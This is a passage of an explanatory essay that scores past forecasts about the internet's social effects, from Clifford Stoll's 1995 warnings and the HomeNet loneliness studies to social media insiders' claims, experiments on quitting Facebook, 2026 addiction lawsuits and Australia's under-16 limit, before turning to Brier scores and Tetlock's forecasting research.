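Admirers treat the passage about shouting as a forecast of social media, but The 1995 Blog's *Re-reading Clifford Stoll's 1995 Internet predictions* (2018) argues that it shows only that the internet was already noisy. Stoll was reporting what he saw on Usenet, a collection of public message boards. It was a good guess that the problem would last as more people went online. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 41 per cent of American adults said they had been harassed online.

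Stoll was less accurate about the quality of online information. Search engines made it easy to find the date of Trafalgar. Volunteers proved able to edit each other's work, though he had assumed there would be no editing without professional editors. When the journal *Nature* asked experts in 2005 to compare 42 science entries, they found about four errors in the average Wikipedia article and three in the average *Encyclopaedia Britannica* one.

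Stoll's claim about schools is unusually easy to check because he gave it a date. He said computer labs were going in where "the music room and the art room used to be", and that in 20 years the country would be full of computer-literate people who had lost touch with what mattered. According to surveys by the US Department of Education, 94 per cent of public elementary schools taught music in 1999–2000, and the same share did ten years later. Visual art fell from 87 to 83 per cent. Dance fell from 20 to 3 per cent and drama from 20 to 4 per cent, but the surveys don't show whether computers were the reason. Stricter testing in reading and mathematics began in the same decade and is at least as likely a cause. The first survey also came too late to catch schools that had converted their music rooms in the mid-1990s.

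### The families in Pittsburgh

Psychologists began testing Stoll's claim about isolation almost as soon as he made it. In 1995 and 1996 Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave Pittsburgh families a computer and an internet connection, in a project called HomeNet. They found the families through high-school journalism programmes and community organisations. Software recorded each person's time online, and participants filled in questionnaires about their moods and social lives before they started and again in May 1997.

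*Internet paradox* (1998) reports on 169 people in 73 households during their first one to two years online. Those who used the internet more talked less with their families at home, saw their social circles shrink, and became lonelier and more depressed. The paradox was that they used it largely to communicate, which usually does people good. Participants who were lonely or depressed at the start did not go on to use the internet more, so the result was not simply a matter of lonely people going online (Harmon 1998, *Researchers Find Sad, Lonely World in Cyberspace*, New York Times).

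The effects were small. BBC News' *Feeling depressed?* (1998) put the increase for an hour a week online at 1 per cent in depression and 0.4 per cent in loneliness. Columbia University's *Online blues?* criticised newspapers for building a panic on a small effect in a non-random sample. The study also had no comparison group without the internet, and many of the participants were teenagers, whose friendships change quickly in any case.

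The researchers went back to the same families in February 1998. Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues (2001), in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, set the old and new results for 208 people side by side:

| Outcome among heavier users | First 12 to 18 months | Over two to three years |
|---|---|---|
| Local and distant social circles | Shrank | No overall effect |
| Talk with family at home | Fell | No overall effect |
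| Loneliness | Rose | Rose at first, then no effect |
| Depressive symptoms | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Stress | Rose | Rose |

The team did not know why stress kept rising. In a remark reprinted by Carnegie Mellon News (2001), Kraut suggested that the internet had become one more item on people's to-do lists.

The researchers also recruited a second sample of Pittsburgh households that had just bought a computer or a television, and followed them in 1998 and 1999. As an experiment, they offered free internet service to a random half of the computer buyers and gave the other half money instead. But within six months 84 per cent of the households given money had gone online anyway, compared with 94 per cent of those offered free service. The groups differed too little in internet access for a useful comparison, so the team compared heavier with lighter users instead.

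*Internet Paradox Revisited* (Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues, 2001; published in the *Journal of Social Issues* in 2002) found that the heavier internet users among these 406 people mostly did better. Their social circles grew, they saw friends and family more often, and they trusted people a little more. If the coefficients are in standard deviations (SD), as such figures usually are, using the internet 1 SD more than average was linked to gains of about 0.12 SD in local social circle and 0.09 SD in face-to-face contact. But the gains went mainly to extraverts. Heavier use made them less lonely but made introverts lonelier.

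Kraut's team thought the harm faded because the internet had changed. Few of the first families' friends and relatives were online in 1995, so time spent online was time away from them. By 1998, more than four times as many Americans had access at home than in 1995. This explanation fits both samples, but the first families may also have just got used to the internet, or the small early effect may have been partly chance.

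Kraut later found evidence that whom people talk to online matters more than how long they spend there. In *Internet Use and Psychological Well-Being* (2015), he and Moira Burke, a researcher at Facebook, reviewed 15 years of his group's studies. One followed 922 Americans for a year from late 2000. Depression rose more among heavier internet users than lighter ones, so the problem had not disappeared. But it fell among people who used the internet to talk to friends and family, and rose among those who used it to meet strangers, especially if they had plenty of friends offline. Events such as losing a job or moving house could still have affected both people's moods and whom they talked to online. Stoll did not distinguish between talking to friends and meeting strangers when he called online chat "a limp substitute for meeting friends over coffee".

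Some specialists were as gloomy as Stoll. Norman Nie, a political scientist at Stanford, surveyed internet users in 2000 and warned, in Stanford Magazine's *Does the Internet Lead to Isolation?*, that the internet "could be the ultimate isolating technology". The sociologist Lee Sproull objected, in Bower's *Survey raises issue of isolated Web users*, that the heaviest users were well-educated people doing office work at home, so their employers, rather than the internet, might be isolating them.

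### Larger studies since

Matti Vuorre and Andrew Przybylski (2024) analysed Gallup interviews with 2.4 million people in 168 countries between 2006 and 2021. They ran 33,792 versions of the analysis because there are many defensible ways to analyse such data. In 85 per cent of the versions, people who had internet access or used the internet regularly reported significantly higher well-being than people who did not. The main exception was that young women online tended to be less satisfied with the place where they lived. Yan Luo, Paul Yip and Qingpeng Zhang (2024) followed 87,559 people aged 50 and over in 23 countries and found slightly fewer depressive symptoms among internet users. Both studies adjusted for income and education, but people who get connected may differ from those who don't in ways that were not recorded.

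Natural experiments are better at isolating the cause, and one supports Stoll. In Italy, how soon a town got fast internet depended partly on how far it was from telephone equipment installed long before. Dante Donati, Ruben Durante and colleagues (2022) compared hospital records from towns nearer to and farther from that equipment. Broadband increased diagnoses of depression, anxiety and other mental disorders among people born between 1985 and 1995, who got it when they were young, but had no such effect on people about ten years older.

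A 2025 experiment instead tested the effect of taking access away. Noah Castelo and colleagues asked 467 smartphone users to block the internet on their phones for two weeks, though they could still call, text and go online on a computer. The researchers chose at random who went first. Depressive symptoms fell, and 91 per cent of participants improved on at least one measure of mood, mental health or attention. Participants also spent more time with other people in person, the trade-off Stoll had in mind. However, they were volunteers who knew what the researchers were testing, and many did not keep the block on throughout.

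Viji Kannan and Peter Veazie calculated from national time diaries that the average time Americans spent with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 34 in 2019, before the pandemic cut it further. The decline coincided with the spread of the internet, but also with that of smartphones, longer working lives and smaller households. The fiercest current argument about the cause concerns social media and teenagers. For the average adult, the evidence is against Stoll's flat statement that networks isolate people, but it is more favourable to him for the young and the shy.

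### Was Stoll typical?

Lists of bad predictions are a poor guide to how well people foresaw the internet, because they include only the predictions that failed. The New Statesman (2016) ended its selection by sending readers to a university archive to "have fun" with "weird and wonderful predictions". The archive is a serious work and the best available way to correct for this selection bias.

Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* holds more than 4,200 statements that about 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995. Janna Anderson, a professor there, compiled it in 2003 with 65 students. According to the university, they listed 200 internet personalities, searched books, newspapers and magazines for their forecasts, and added forecasts by other people that they came across. They sorted the forecasters subjectively into eight types, including pioneers, research scientists,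 business leaders, politicians and journalists. Stoll is listed as an author or journalist, so a reader who searched only the scientists would miss him.

The database reduces selection bias but does not remove it. It favours people who were already well known and remarks that journalists thought worth printing. It also overrepresents Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte, the head of MIT's Media Lab, because both had written books full of predictions.

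A study by Connie Book suggests that Stoll was unusual. She analysed several hundred predictions from 1993 to 1995, and Elon University's *The Evolution of Imagining the Internet* summarises her findings. Most of her themes were about the transformation of society, economies, schools and professions. The only theme about harm concerned security and privacy, where Stoll was an optimist. The list of themes doesn't show how many predictions were warnings, but it fits his recollection of arguing against the prevailing view.

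Other doubters in Elon University's archive made narrower claims. Dinty Moore wrote in *The Emperor's Virtual Clothes* (1995) that Americans had been cocooning themselves for decades and that the internet was a symptom, "not the root cause". The MIT social psychologist Sherry Turkle, who had studied people and computers for years, was undecided. She asked whether life online was a giant waste of time or the start of a new way of thinking about the self. She later moved towards Stoll's view in *Alone Together* (2011).

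Nobody appears to have scored the whole collection. Anderson's team declined to mark the predictions right or wrong because in 2003 it was too soon to judge most of them. Anderson said in InternetNews' *Internet Elite Look Ahead* that the "prescience of many experts" had struck the team, but that was only an impression. Anderson's book *Imagining the Internet* (2005) revisits selected forecasts, including failed optimistic ones of world peace and a paperless society. Elon University's *Digital Life 2020* (2020) compares forecasts with events, but only on eight trends, and the forecasts date from 2005 to 2011. Somebody could now draw a few hundred of the 4,200 statements at random, discard the vague ones and score the rest. Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early '90s Predictions Database* lists "social withdrawal/addiction" as a separate subject, which would make Stoll's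 main warning easy to compare with other people's.

Without such a score, explanations of why some forecasters were right are mostly guesswork. Quartz reviewed 25 predictions from the mid-1990s and concluded that the successful forecasters understood the technology well enough to reason from first principles. But Stoll understood it better than most journalists, and another failed prediction from the period came from a man who had invented part of the technology.

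### Metcalfe eats his column

Robert Metcalfe developed Ethernet in 1973 and later won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In the magazine *InfoWorld* in December 1995, he predicted that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse", according to Elon University.

He gave 11 reasons. In an extract kept by Elon University, the one about capacity was that overloads were already common and the network's rules for moving data handled them badly. Customers paid a flat rate regardless of use, so he thought companies could never finance the capacity that growth would require. He also expected security breaches and demand for video to add to the strain.

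Some of Metcalfe's engineering argument was sound. The online service America Online went down for 19 hours in August 1996. But the failures stayed local, and the internet kept growing because investors, whose behavior he had predicted less well, paid for new lines long before there were profits to justify them.

Metcalfe had promised to eat the column if he was wrong. The 1995 Blog's *Prediction of the year, 1995* (2015) describes how, at a conference in April 1997, he first offered to eat a cake decorated to look like the column. The audience booed, so he put the torn-up page in a blender with some water and drank it. He said in 2015 that he was probably better known for the mistake than for Ethernet.

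### Four counts

| Count | Stoll: people won't use it | Stoll: it will do harm | Kraut's group, 1998 | Metcalfe, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Mostly wrong, though shops, offices and teachers survived | Partly right on isolation and harassment, mostly wrong on music and art | Right for these families at first; most of the harm then faded | Wrong |
| Size | Far too dismissive | Gave no figures; average effects are small or positive | Small, and reported as small | Far too large |
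| Timing | Wrong within months on books and air tickets | Music lessons outlasted most of his 20 years; otherwise undated | Described the present | Failed within 13 months |
| Cause | Took temporary faults for permanent ones | Right that time online can replace time with friends, but ignored whom people talk to | Left open at first; later traced to whom people talk to | Right about the strain, wrong about who would pay to relieve it |

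People who mock Stoll and people who admire him usually quote different sentences. Kraut also published a gloomy finding, but he had recorded who used the internet and for how long, so he could discover within three years that the finding no longer held. Stoll had only his own experience online as evidence, and he took 15 years to say publicly that he had been wrong.

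## Social media's engineers and the psychologists who disagree about harm

Clifford Stoll had used the internet for two decades when he criticised it. Most of the technologists who later warned about social media had helped to build it, and some had grown rich from it.

The earliest of these critics was Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality. In *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010) he complained that sites like Facebook squeeze people into standard profiles and bring out mob behaviour. In *Ten Arguments for Deleting Your Social Media Accounts Right Now* (2018) he also argued that companies modify users' behaviour for advertisers, make people unhappy and make politics impossible.

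In February 2013, Tristan Harris, a product manager at Google, sent colleagues a 141-slide presentation urging them to stop distracting people. After leaving Google, he compared the phone to a slot machine in a 2016 essay. Someone who pulls down to refresh a feed may get something pleasant or nothing, and the uncertainty keeps them pulling.

In November 2017 Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said that its founders had asked how to take up as much of people's time and attention as possible, and had knowingly exploited "a vulnerability in human psychology". He added, "God only knows what it's doing to our children's brains." That same month Chamath Palihapitiya, Facebook's former head of user growth, told Stanford students that he felt "tremendous guilt" and that "dopamine-driven feedback loops" were destroying how society works. A few weeks later he wrote that he believed Facebook was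 a force for good.

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, wrote in a 2019 open letter that advertising income rewards clickbait and that online debate had unintentionally become outraged and polarised. Frances Haugen, an engineer by training and a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of internal documents. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal and testified to the US Senate in October 2021.

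Between them they made three main claims.

| | Companies design products to be compulsive | Social media damages young people's mental health | Social media polarises politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanier, 2010 and 2018 | Yes, in 2018 | Said it made people of all ages unhappy | Yes |
| Harris, from 2013 | Yes | Added later | Added later |
| Parker, 2017 | Yes | Raised it as a fear | No |
| Palihapitiya, 2017 | Yes | Not specifically | Yes |
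| Berners-Lee, 2017 to 2019 | Blamed advertising income | No | Yes |
| Haugen, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Few of these warnings were early. The psychologist Kimberly Young began publishing on internet addiction in 1996, and in 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics warned doctors about "Facebook depression". When Parker and Palihapitiya spoke, the psychologist Jean Twenge had already asked in *The Atlantic* whether smartphones had destroyed a generation, and many people were blaming Facebook for the 2016 election. Lanier and Harris can claim to have spoken before the alarm became widespread, but Lanier's 2010 book was mostly about individuality and creative work, and Harris's slides were about distraction.

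### Do people use the apps more than they want to?

Harris and Parker knew first-hand what the companies were trying to do, and the companies were fairly open about it. In 2014 Nir Eyal published *Hooked*, a handbook for companies that wanted to build habit-forming products. But a company can try to hold people's attention, as novelists do, without making them use its product compulsively, that is, more than they themselves want to.

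Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) studied habit and self-control in *Digital Addiction*, an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. They paid a random group to cut down on social media and other tempting apps for three weeks, which reduced their use by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, their use was still 19 minutes a day lower, so part of their earlier use had been habit. The economists gave another random group a tool for limiting their own future use. This group cut their time by 22 minutes a day without being paid to use the tool. People without self-control problems would have no reason to limit themselves in this way. The economists estimated that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use.

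That finding supports the insiders. But Lanier's first argument, titled "you are losing your free will", goes well beyond it, since people apparently wanted more than two-thirds of their social media use.

The insiders were weaker on the psychology. Harris illustrated the danger of endless feeds with an experiment by Brian Wansink, in which people ate 73 per cent more soup from bowls that secretly refilled. Cornell University found in 2018 that Wansink had committed academic misconduct. Harris could not have known that when he cited the experiment in 2016, but he was relying on a striking result from a field whose standards of evidence he was not trained to judge.

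### One set of surveys, two readings

Jean Twenge, who studies differences between generations, and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt think social media has done great harm to adolescents. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Haidt argued that smartphones changed childhood between about 2010 and 2015, leaving children with less sleep and less time with friends, and less able to concentrate. Amy Orben, Andrew Przybylski and Candice Odgers, who have long studied adolescents and digital technology, think the effects are small or unproven.

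Much of the disagreement is over the same surveys of teenagers' habits and moods, chiefly two American and one British. Twenge and colleagues (2018) reported that depressive symptoms among American teenagers had risen since about 2010 and that teenagers who spent more time on screens had more symptoms. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed data on 355,358 adolescents from those surveys. They ran the analysis in many defensible ways, as Przybylski later did with the Gallup interviews, and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being. Eating potatoes regularly had nearly as negative an association with well-being, and wearing glasses had a more negative one.

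Twenge, Haidt and their colleagues replied that this average mixed social media with television, and girls with boys. When they ran a similar analysis on social media alone, they found correlations of up to about 0.2 between its use and poor mental health among girls.

They also objected to the way Orben and Przybylski expressed the result. Take an invented group of girls, half of them heavy users, in which 20 per cent are depressed. Suppose the figure is 27 per cent among heavy users and 13 per cent among light users. The correlation between heavy use and depression is then

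*r* = (0.27 − 0.13) × 0.5 / √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.175.

Squaring the correlation gives 0.03, so heavy use accounts for 3 per cent of the variation in depression among these girls. That sounds trivial, yet the heavy users are twice as likely as the light users to be depressed. Even Orben and Przybylski's 0.4 per cent would correspond, in a group like this, to depression rates of 22.5 per cent among heavy users and 17.5 per cent among light users.

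Neither way of putting it shows what causes what. Odgers, reviewing Haidt's book in *Nature* in 2024, argued that young people who already have mental health problems use social media differently from others, so the unhappiness may come first. Haidt's best answer is a US government survey in which the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who had had a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12 per cent in 2010 to 29 per cent in 2021. But among boys and girls together, the share fell from about 21 per cent in 2021 to about 15 per cent in 2024, which is awkward for him because teenagers had not given up social media. Recovery from the pandemic may explain part of the fall, but if so, the pandemic also explains part of the peak.

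The two camps disagree less than their public statements suggest. Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022) followed British adolescents and found that heavier social media use predicted slightly lower life satisfaction a year later at particular ages, among them 11 to 13 for girls. Haidt was known for studying moral judgement, so he was partly outside his field too. He put his list of studies in a public document and invited critics to comment on it, which is roughly what Ballantyne recommends for people who make judgements outside their field.

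### What happens when people quit

Experiments can avoid the question of whether heavy use or low well-being came first. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Gentzkow, Luca Braghieri and Sarah Eichmeyer recruited American adults on Facebook and paid a random group to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the November 2018 elections. This freed about an hour a day, which the group spent partly watching television alone and partly with friends and family. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations on an index, compared with people who stayed on Facebook. The gap in well-being between heavy and light users before the experiment was considerably larger, so surveys that compare such users probably do exaggerate the effect.

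Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004 and spread to other American colleges over the next two and a half years, which created a natural experiment. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) matched the dates it reached 775 colleges with about 430,000 responses to a student health survey. They compared how mental health changed at colleges that had just got Facebook with how it changed over the same period at colleges still waiting. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. The harm was greater among students likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those who lived off campus.

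Facebook had no "like" button or phone app in those years, and no news feed until September 2006, so the students' mental health got worse before Facebook had most of the features that Harris and Parker blamed. That suggests seeing other people's apparently happy lives was enough to harm them.

In the largest experiment, researchers working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, paid randomly chosen groups of users to leave Facebook or Instagram in the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. Allcott and colleagues (2025) reported the effects on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety.

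| Study | People | Comparison | Change in mood or mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 | 1,661 Facebook users | Four weeks off against staying on | Better by 0.09 SD |
| Braghieri and colleagues, 2022 | About 430,000 student responses | Colleges with Facebook against those still waiting | Worse by 0.085 SD |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2025 | 19,857 Facebook users | Six weeks off against one week off | Better by 0.06 SD |
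| Allcott and colleagues, 2025 | 15,585 Instagram users | Six weeks off against one week off | Better by 0.04 SD |

These effects are all small and in the same direction. A gain of 0.09 SD moves an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. A small shift can still matter for people who are close to being ill. If 10 per cent of students are depressed and everybody's mental health worsens by 0.085 SD, the share rises to about 11.6 per cent, or about one extra case for every six existing ones.

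Participants in the experiments inevitably know whether they have quit, so some will report feeling better because they expected to. They were also adults, while Twenge and Haidt worry mainly about girls of 10 to 15. The nearest evidence is an exploratory result from 2020, in which leaving Instagram improved the mood of women under 25 by about 0.11 standard deviations.

According to a court filing by American school districts, made public in November 2025, Meta ran a study in 2020 in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it had dropped the study because the method was flawed.

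### When everyone else stays online

Haidt objects that these experiments remove one person from a network and leave the network in place. Suppose 30 classmates who used to meet in the park now message each other from their bedrooms. If one quits, she finds the park empty and misses the messages, so she may feel no better. If all 30 quit, the park fills up again. An experiment on one classmate at a time would find little or no harm even if messaging had left the whole class worse off.

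Some evidence suggests that people feel trapped in this way. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave an app for four weeks. On average, they wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if everyone else stayed, but they would have paid $28 and $10 to have everyone at their college leave, including themselves.

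The arrival of Facebook at whole colleges did almost the same amount of harm as four weeks of quitting undid. If group effects were much larger than individual ones, it should have done far more. This comparison is weak, though, because early Facebook took up much less of a student's day than today's apps do. Matti Vuorre and Przybylski (2023) compared the spread of Facebook with well-being in 72 countries and found no sign of harm, but national averages could easily hide harm to 13-year-old girls.

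A trial that randomises whole groups of teenagers would be a better test. Orben and the epidemiologist Dan Lewer announced one in January 2026, with about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 at ten schools in Bradford, England. They plan to cut social media time for whole year groups rather than individuals, so that friends cut back together.

### Polarisation

Specialists warned about online division long before the insiders did. In a 1996 paper, Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson, who studied the economics of information at MIT, asked whether electronic communities would become a "global village" or "cyberbalkans". They started from the premise that people have limited attention and can keep up with only so many others.

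A chess enthusiast in a small town might have time for ten acquaintances. Without a network, perhaps one of the ten plays chess, and the other nine bring her different interests and opinions. With a network, she can reach thousands of chess players. If she prefers their company, all ten of her acquaintances will be chess players, and she will lose touch with her neighbours. If she likes variety, she can use the same network to meet people more varied than anyone in town. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson concluded that the outcome depends on what people want, and that fragmentation was possible but not inevitable.

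Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) found that in 2020 the median American Facebook user got about half of what they saw from politically like-minded sources and only about 15 per cent from the other side. But in an experiment with 23,377 users, the researchers cut the like-minded material by about a third for a random group and found no measurable change in political attitudes.

Other experiments from the same project, which academics ran jointly with Meta, had similar results. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months, in samples of about 23,000 Facebook and 21,000 Instagram users. People spent much less time on the apps, but their opinions became no less polarised. Leaving Facebook or Instagram for six weeks also changed polarisation by close to zero. In a 2018 experiment, four weeks away from Facebook reduced an index of polarised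 views by 0.16 standard deviations, but did not significantly reduce dislike of the other party.

The 2020 results may understate what the feed does in ordinary times. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election to suppress misinformation, so the feed used for comparison was not the usual one.

Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, found more of an effect. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) wrote a browser extension that moved posts expressing hostility to political opponents up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Participants who saw fewer such posts felt warmer towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. These shifts were small, but Piccardi's team compared them with about three years of change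 in the country as a whole. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found that turning on X's ranked feed moved users' opinions on some issues to the right, while turning it off did not move them back. One reason may be that users had followed new accounts while the ranked feed was on and kept seeing their posts afterwards. If so, experiments that only switch a ranked feed off will miss some of its effects.

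Long-run trends fit the insiders' claim less well. Levi Boxell, Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2017) found that polarisation had risen fastest among Americans over 65, who used the internet and social media least. Polarisation had also been rising for decades before Facebook existed.

Haugen's documents contain the best evidence for a group effect that experiments on users would miss. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour posts that provoked comments and shares. European political parties complained to the company that this was pushing them to attack opponents, and one Polish party's staff estimated that the negative share of their posts had risen from half to 80 per cent. Politicians who become nastier to win attention on Facebook also affect voters who have never had an account, and experiments on users leave those voters out.

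### The American trials

Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, describe the first verdict in the thousands of American lawsuits over social media addiction. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, much the same features Harris listed in 2016. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Meta was to pay 70 per cent of the total.

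The jurors had to find only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, not that social media had caused her mental illness. They had to disregard what she had read and watched, since American law protects companies from liability for users' posts. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had named social media as the cause. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with her. In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July.

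Meta also lost in New Mexico, where the state accused it of harming children's mental health and concealing what it knew about child sexual exploitation. The jury imposed $375 million in penalties in March and the judge added $567 million in August, according to AsiaOne's *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

On 26 August, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with nearly all the states for up to $17.1 billion. According to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide like counts from them and offer a feed that does not use their personal data. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal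 and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the settlement does not cover infinite scroll and that about $5 billion of the money depends on rivals accepting similar terms. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

A second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers' depression, anxiety and eating disorders, ended without a verdict when Snap, the last of the four defendants, settled on 2 November, after jury selection had begun (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). In Bansal's *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial* (2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson says the companies have decent defences on causation, because it is hard to show that a specific feature harmed a particular person, but are not sympathetic defendants.

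These cases are much better evidence of what the companies knew and intended than of how much harm social media does. Jurors can judge knowledge and intent from internal emails, but they can't tell from one woman's life how many other girls would have been depressed without social media. When a case settles, no jury decides either question.

### Australia's age limit

In December 2025 Australia began requiring the main platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) gives the first official figures. Between December and March, the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. The share who used a platform, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent.

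University of Newcastle researchers followed 408 Australians aged 12 to 17 over the same months and found much the same. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), more than 85 per cent of under-16s were still using restricted platforms, and 15 to 19 per cent of the adolescents reported using a fake account. Daily use held steady at ages 12 and 13 and fell slightly at 14 and 15. Holt's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (2026) reports no significant change in the use of AI chatbots, so children did not turn to those instead.

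So far Australia's law has tested whether platforms can check ages, not whether social media harms children. If about 4% of children stopped using the apps, and each one's mood improved by 0.1 SD as a result, the average for all Australian children would rise by only 0.004 SD. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* reports that the official follow-up survey covered 803 children, too few to detect such a small change. If enforcement improves, researchers will be able to compare children just under 16 with those just over it, in a useful natural experiment that affects whole groups of friends at once.

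### What the insiders were in a position to know

Parker knew what Facebook's founders had set out to do because he had worked with them. He said only God knew what Facebook was doing to children's brains, and his inside knowledge indeed gave him no way to tell whether a depressed 14-year-old would have been depressed without it. Palihapitiya made a remark about dopamine, but his job had been to increase the number of users, not to measure Facebook's effects on their brains.

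Haugen was a better witness on mental health because she disclosed the work of Facebook's own researchers. They wrote on one slide that Instagram worsened body image for one in three teenage girls, but the figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Facebook replied that on 11 other problems, including loneliness and sadness, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Both findings rely on the girls' own views of how Instagram affected them, which may be wrong.

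| Count | Compulsive design | Young people's mental health | Polarised politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Right: people use the apps more than they want to | Probably right, though the best experiments are on adults | Mixed: hostile posts increase dislike, but leaving Facebook in 2020 did not reduce it |
| Size | Nearly a third of use, so talk of lost free will is too strong | Small on average, perhaps larger for young women; far below the language of the warnings | Small in experiments; effects through politicians unmeasured |
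| Timing | Harris was early; Parker and Palihapitiya described the past | Mostly came after the rise in depression had begun | Came decades after American polarisation began to rise |
| Cause | Right about the companies' aims; little evidence on single features | Comparison with others has better support than dopamine | Right that ranking can matter, but the heaviest users did not polarise fastest |

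Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson were right to make their warning conditional, since people did cluster with the like-minded, but they did not predict when this would happen or how much. Among the psychologists, Orben, Przybylski and Odgers have been closer to right about the size of the harm. Twenge and Haidt were right to look specifically at girls and at social media, and the effects found in experiments, though small, are mostly in the direction they expected. Neither side can claim to have been right about 12-year-olds until researchers test them in groups.

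## How specialists and outsiders do when their forecasts are scored

Famous cases can't give a success rate, so some researchers have collected large numbers of forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, then scored them all by the same rule. They have mostly compared specialists' forecasts with those of other educated people, generalist forecasters, or simple arithmetic.

### How to mark a probability

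The usual rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *p*, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

score = (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who says 50 per cent to everything always scores 0.25.

In 2022 a group of specialists put the chance of an AI system winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6 per cent. A group of superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) put it at 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. On a scale where lower is better, the specialists score (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84 and the superforecasters (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95, both very poor. If the systems had failed, the scores would have been 0.007 and 0.0005, both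 very good. One question is weak evidence of skill, so researchers average scores over many.

Squaring the error discourages exaggeration. Suppose someone correctly thinks that an event has a 70 per cent chance. If they say 70 per cent, they will score 0.09 seven times in ten and 0.49 the other three, an average of 0.21. If they say 100 per cent to sound impressive, they will average 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50 per cent.

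The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains an easier-to-understand version of this score used by ForecastBench, a project that compares human and AI forecasters. Someone who is always certain and always right scores 100, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 50. The typical superforecaster gets 68.9, the same as a person whose every probability misses by 31.1 percentage points. Ordinary people average 62.8, so both groups score closer to someone who always says 50 per cent than to a perfect forecaster.

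### Specialists and dabblers

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began the best-known study in the 1980s, after noticing that eminent analysts of the Cold War disagreed about almost everything. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question had three possible answers, such as a country's inflation rising, falling or staying about the same.

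According to Harford, the specialists barely beat random guessing among the three answers. They did worse than simple rules that assumed recent trends would continue. Tetlock also had them forecast on subjects outside their own, so that a specialist on the Soviet Union might answer questions about Canada. They did about as well as the specialists in those subjects. Undergraduates who had read only a short briefing did much worse, so some knowledge helped a lot, but further knowledge added little.

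How forecasters reasoned mattered more than what they had studied. Forecasters who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on several, and they did worst on long-range questions in their own specialty. Wiener's forecast of mass unemployment also rested on one powerful argument, although he was forecasting outside his specialty.

Tetlock's results are encouraging for outsiders, but his dabblers were mostly political scientists, economists and journalists, who knew how elections and governments usually behave, whatever the country. An engineer forecasting loneliness or unemployment is working much further outside their own field, and may forecast more like his undergraduates.

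### Social scientists against a straight line

Social scientists study loneliness and polarisation. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) reports two tournaments that tested how well they forecast such things. In the first, 86 teams received past data on American trends such as life satisfaction, political polarisation, racial bias and the mood of social media posts, then forecast monthly values for the year beginning in May 2020.

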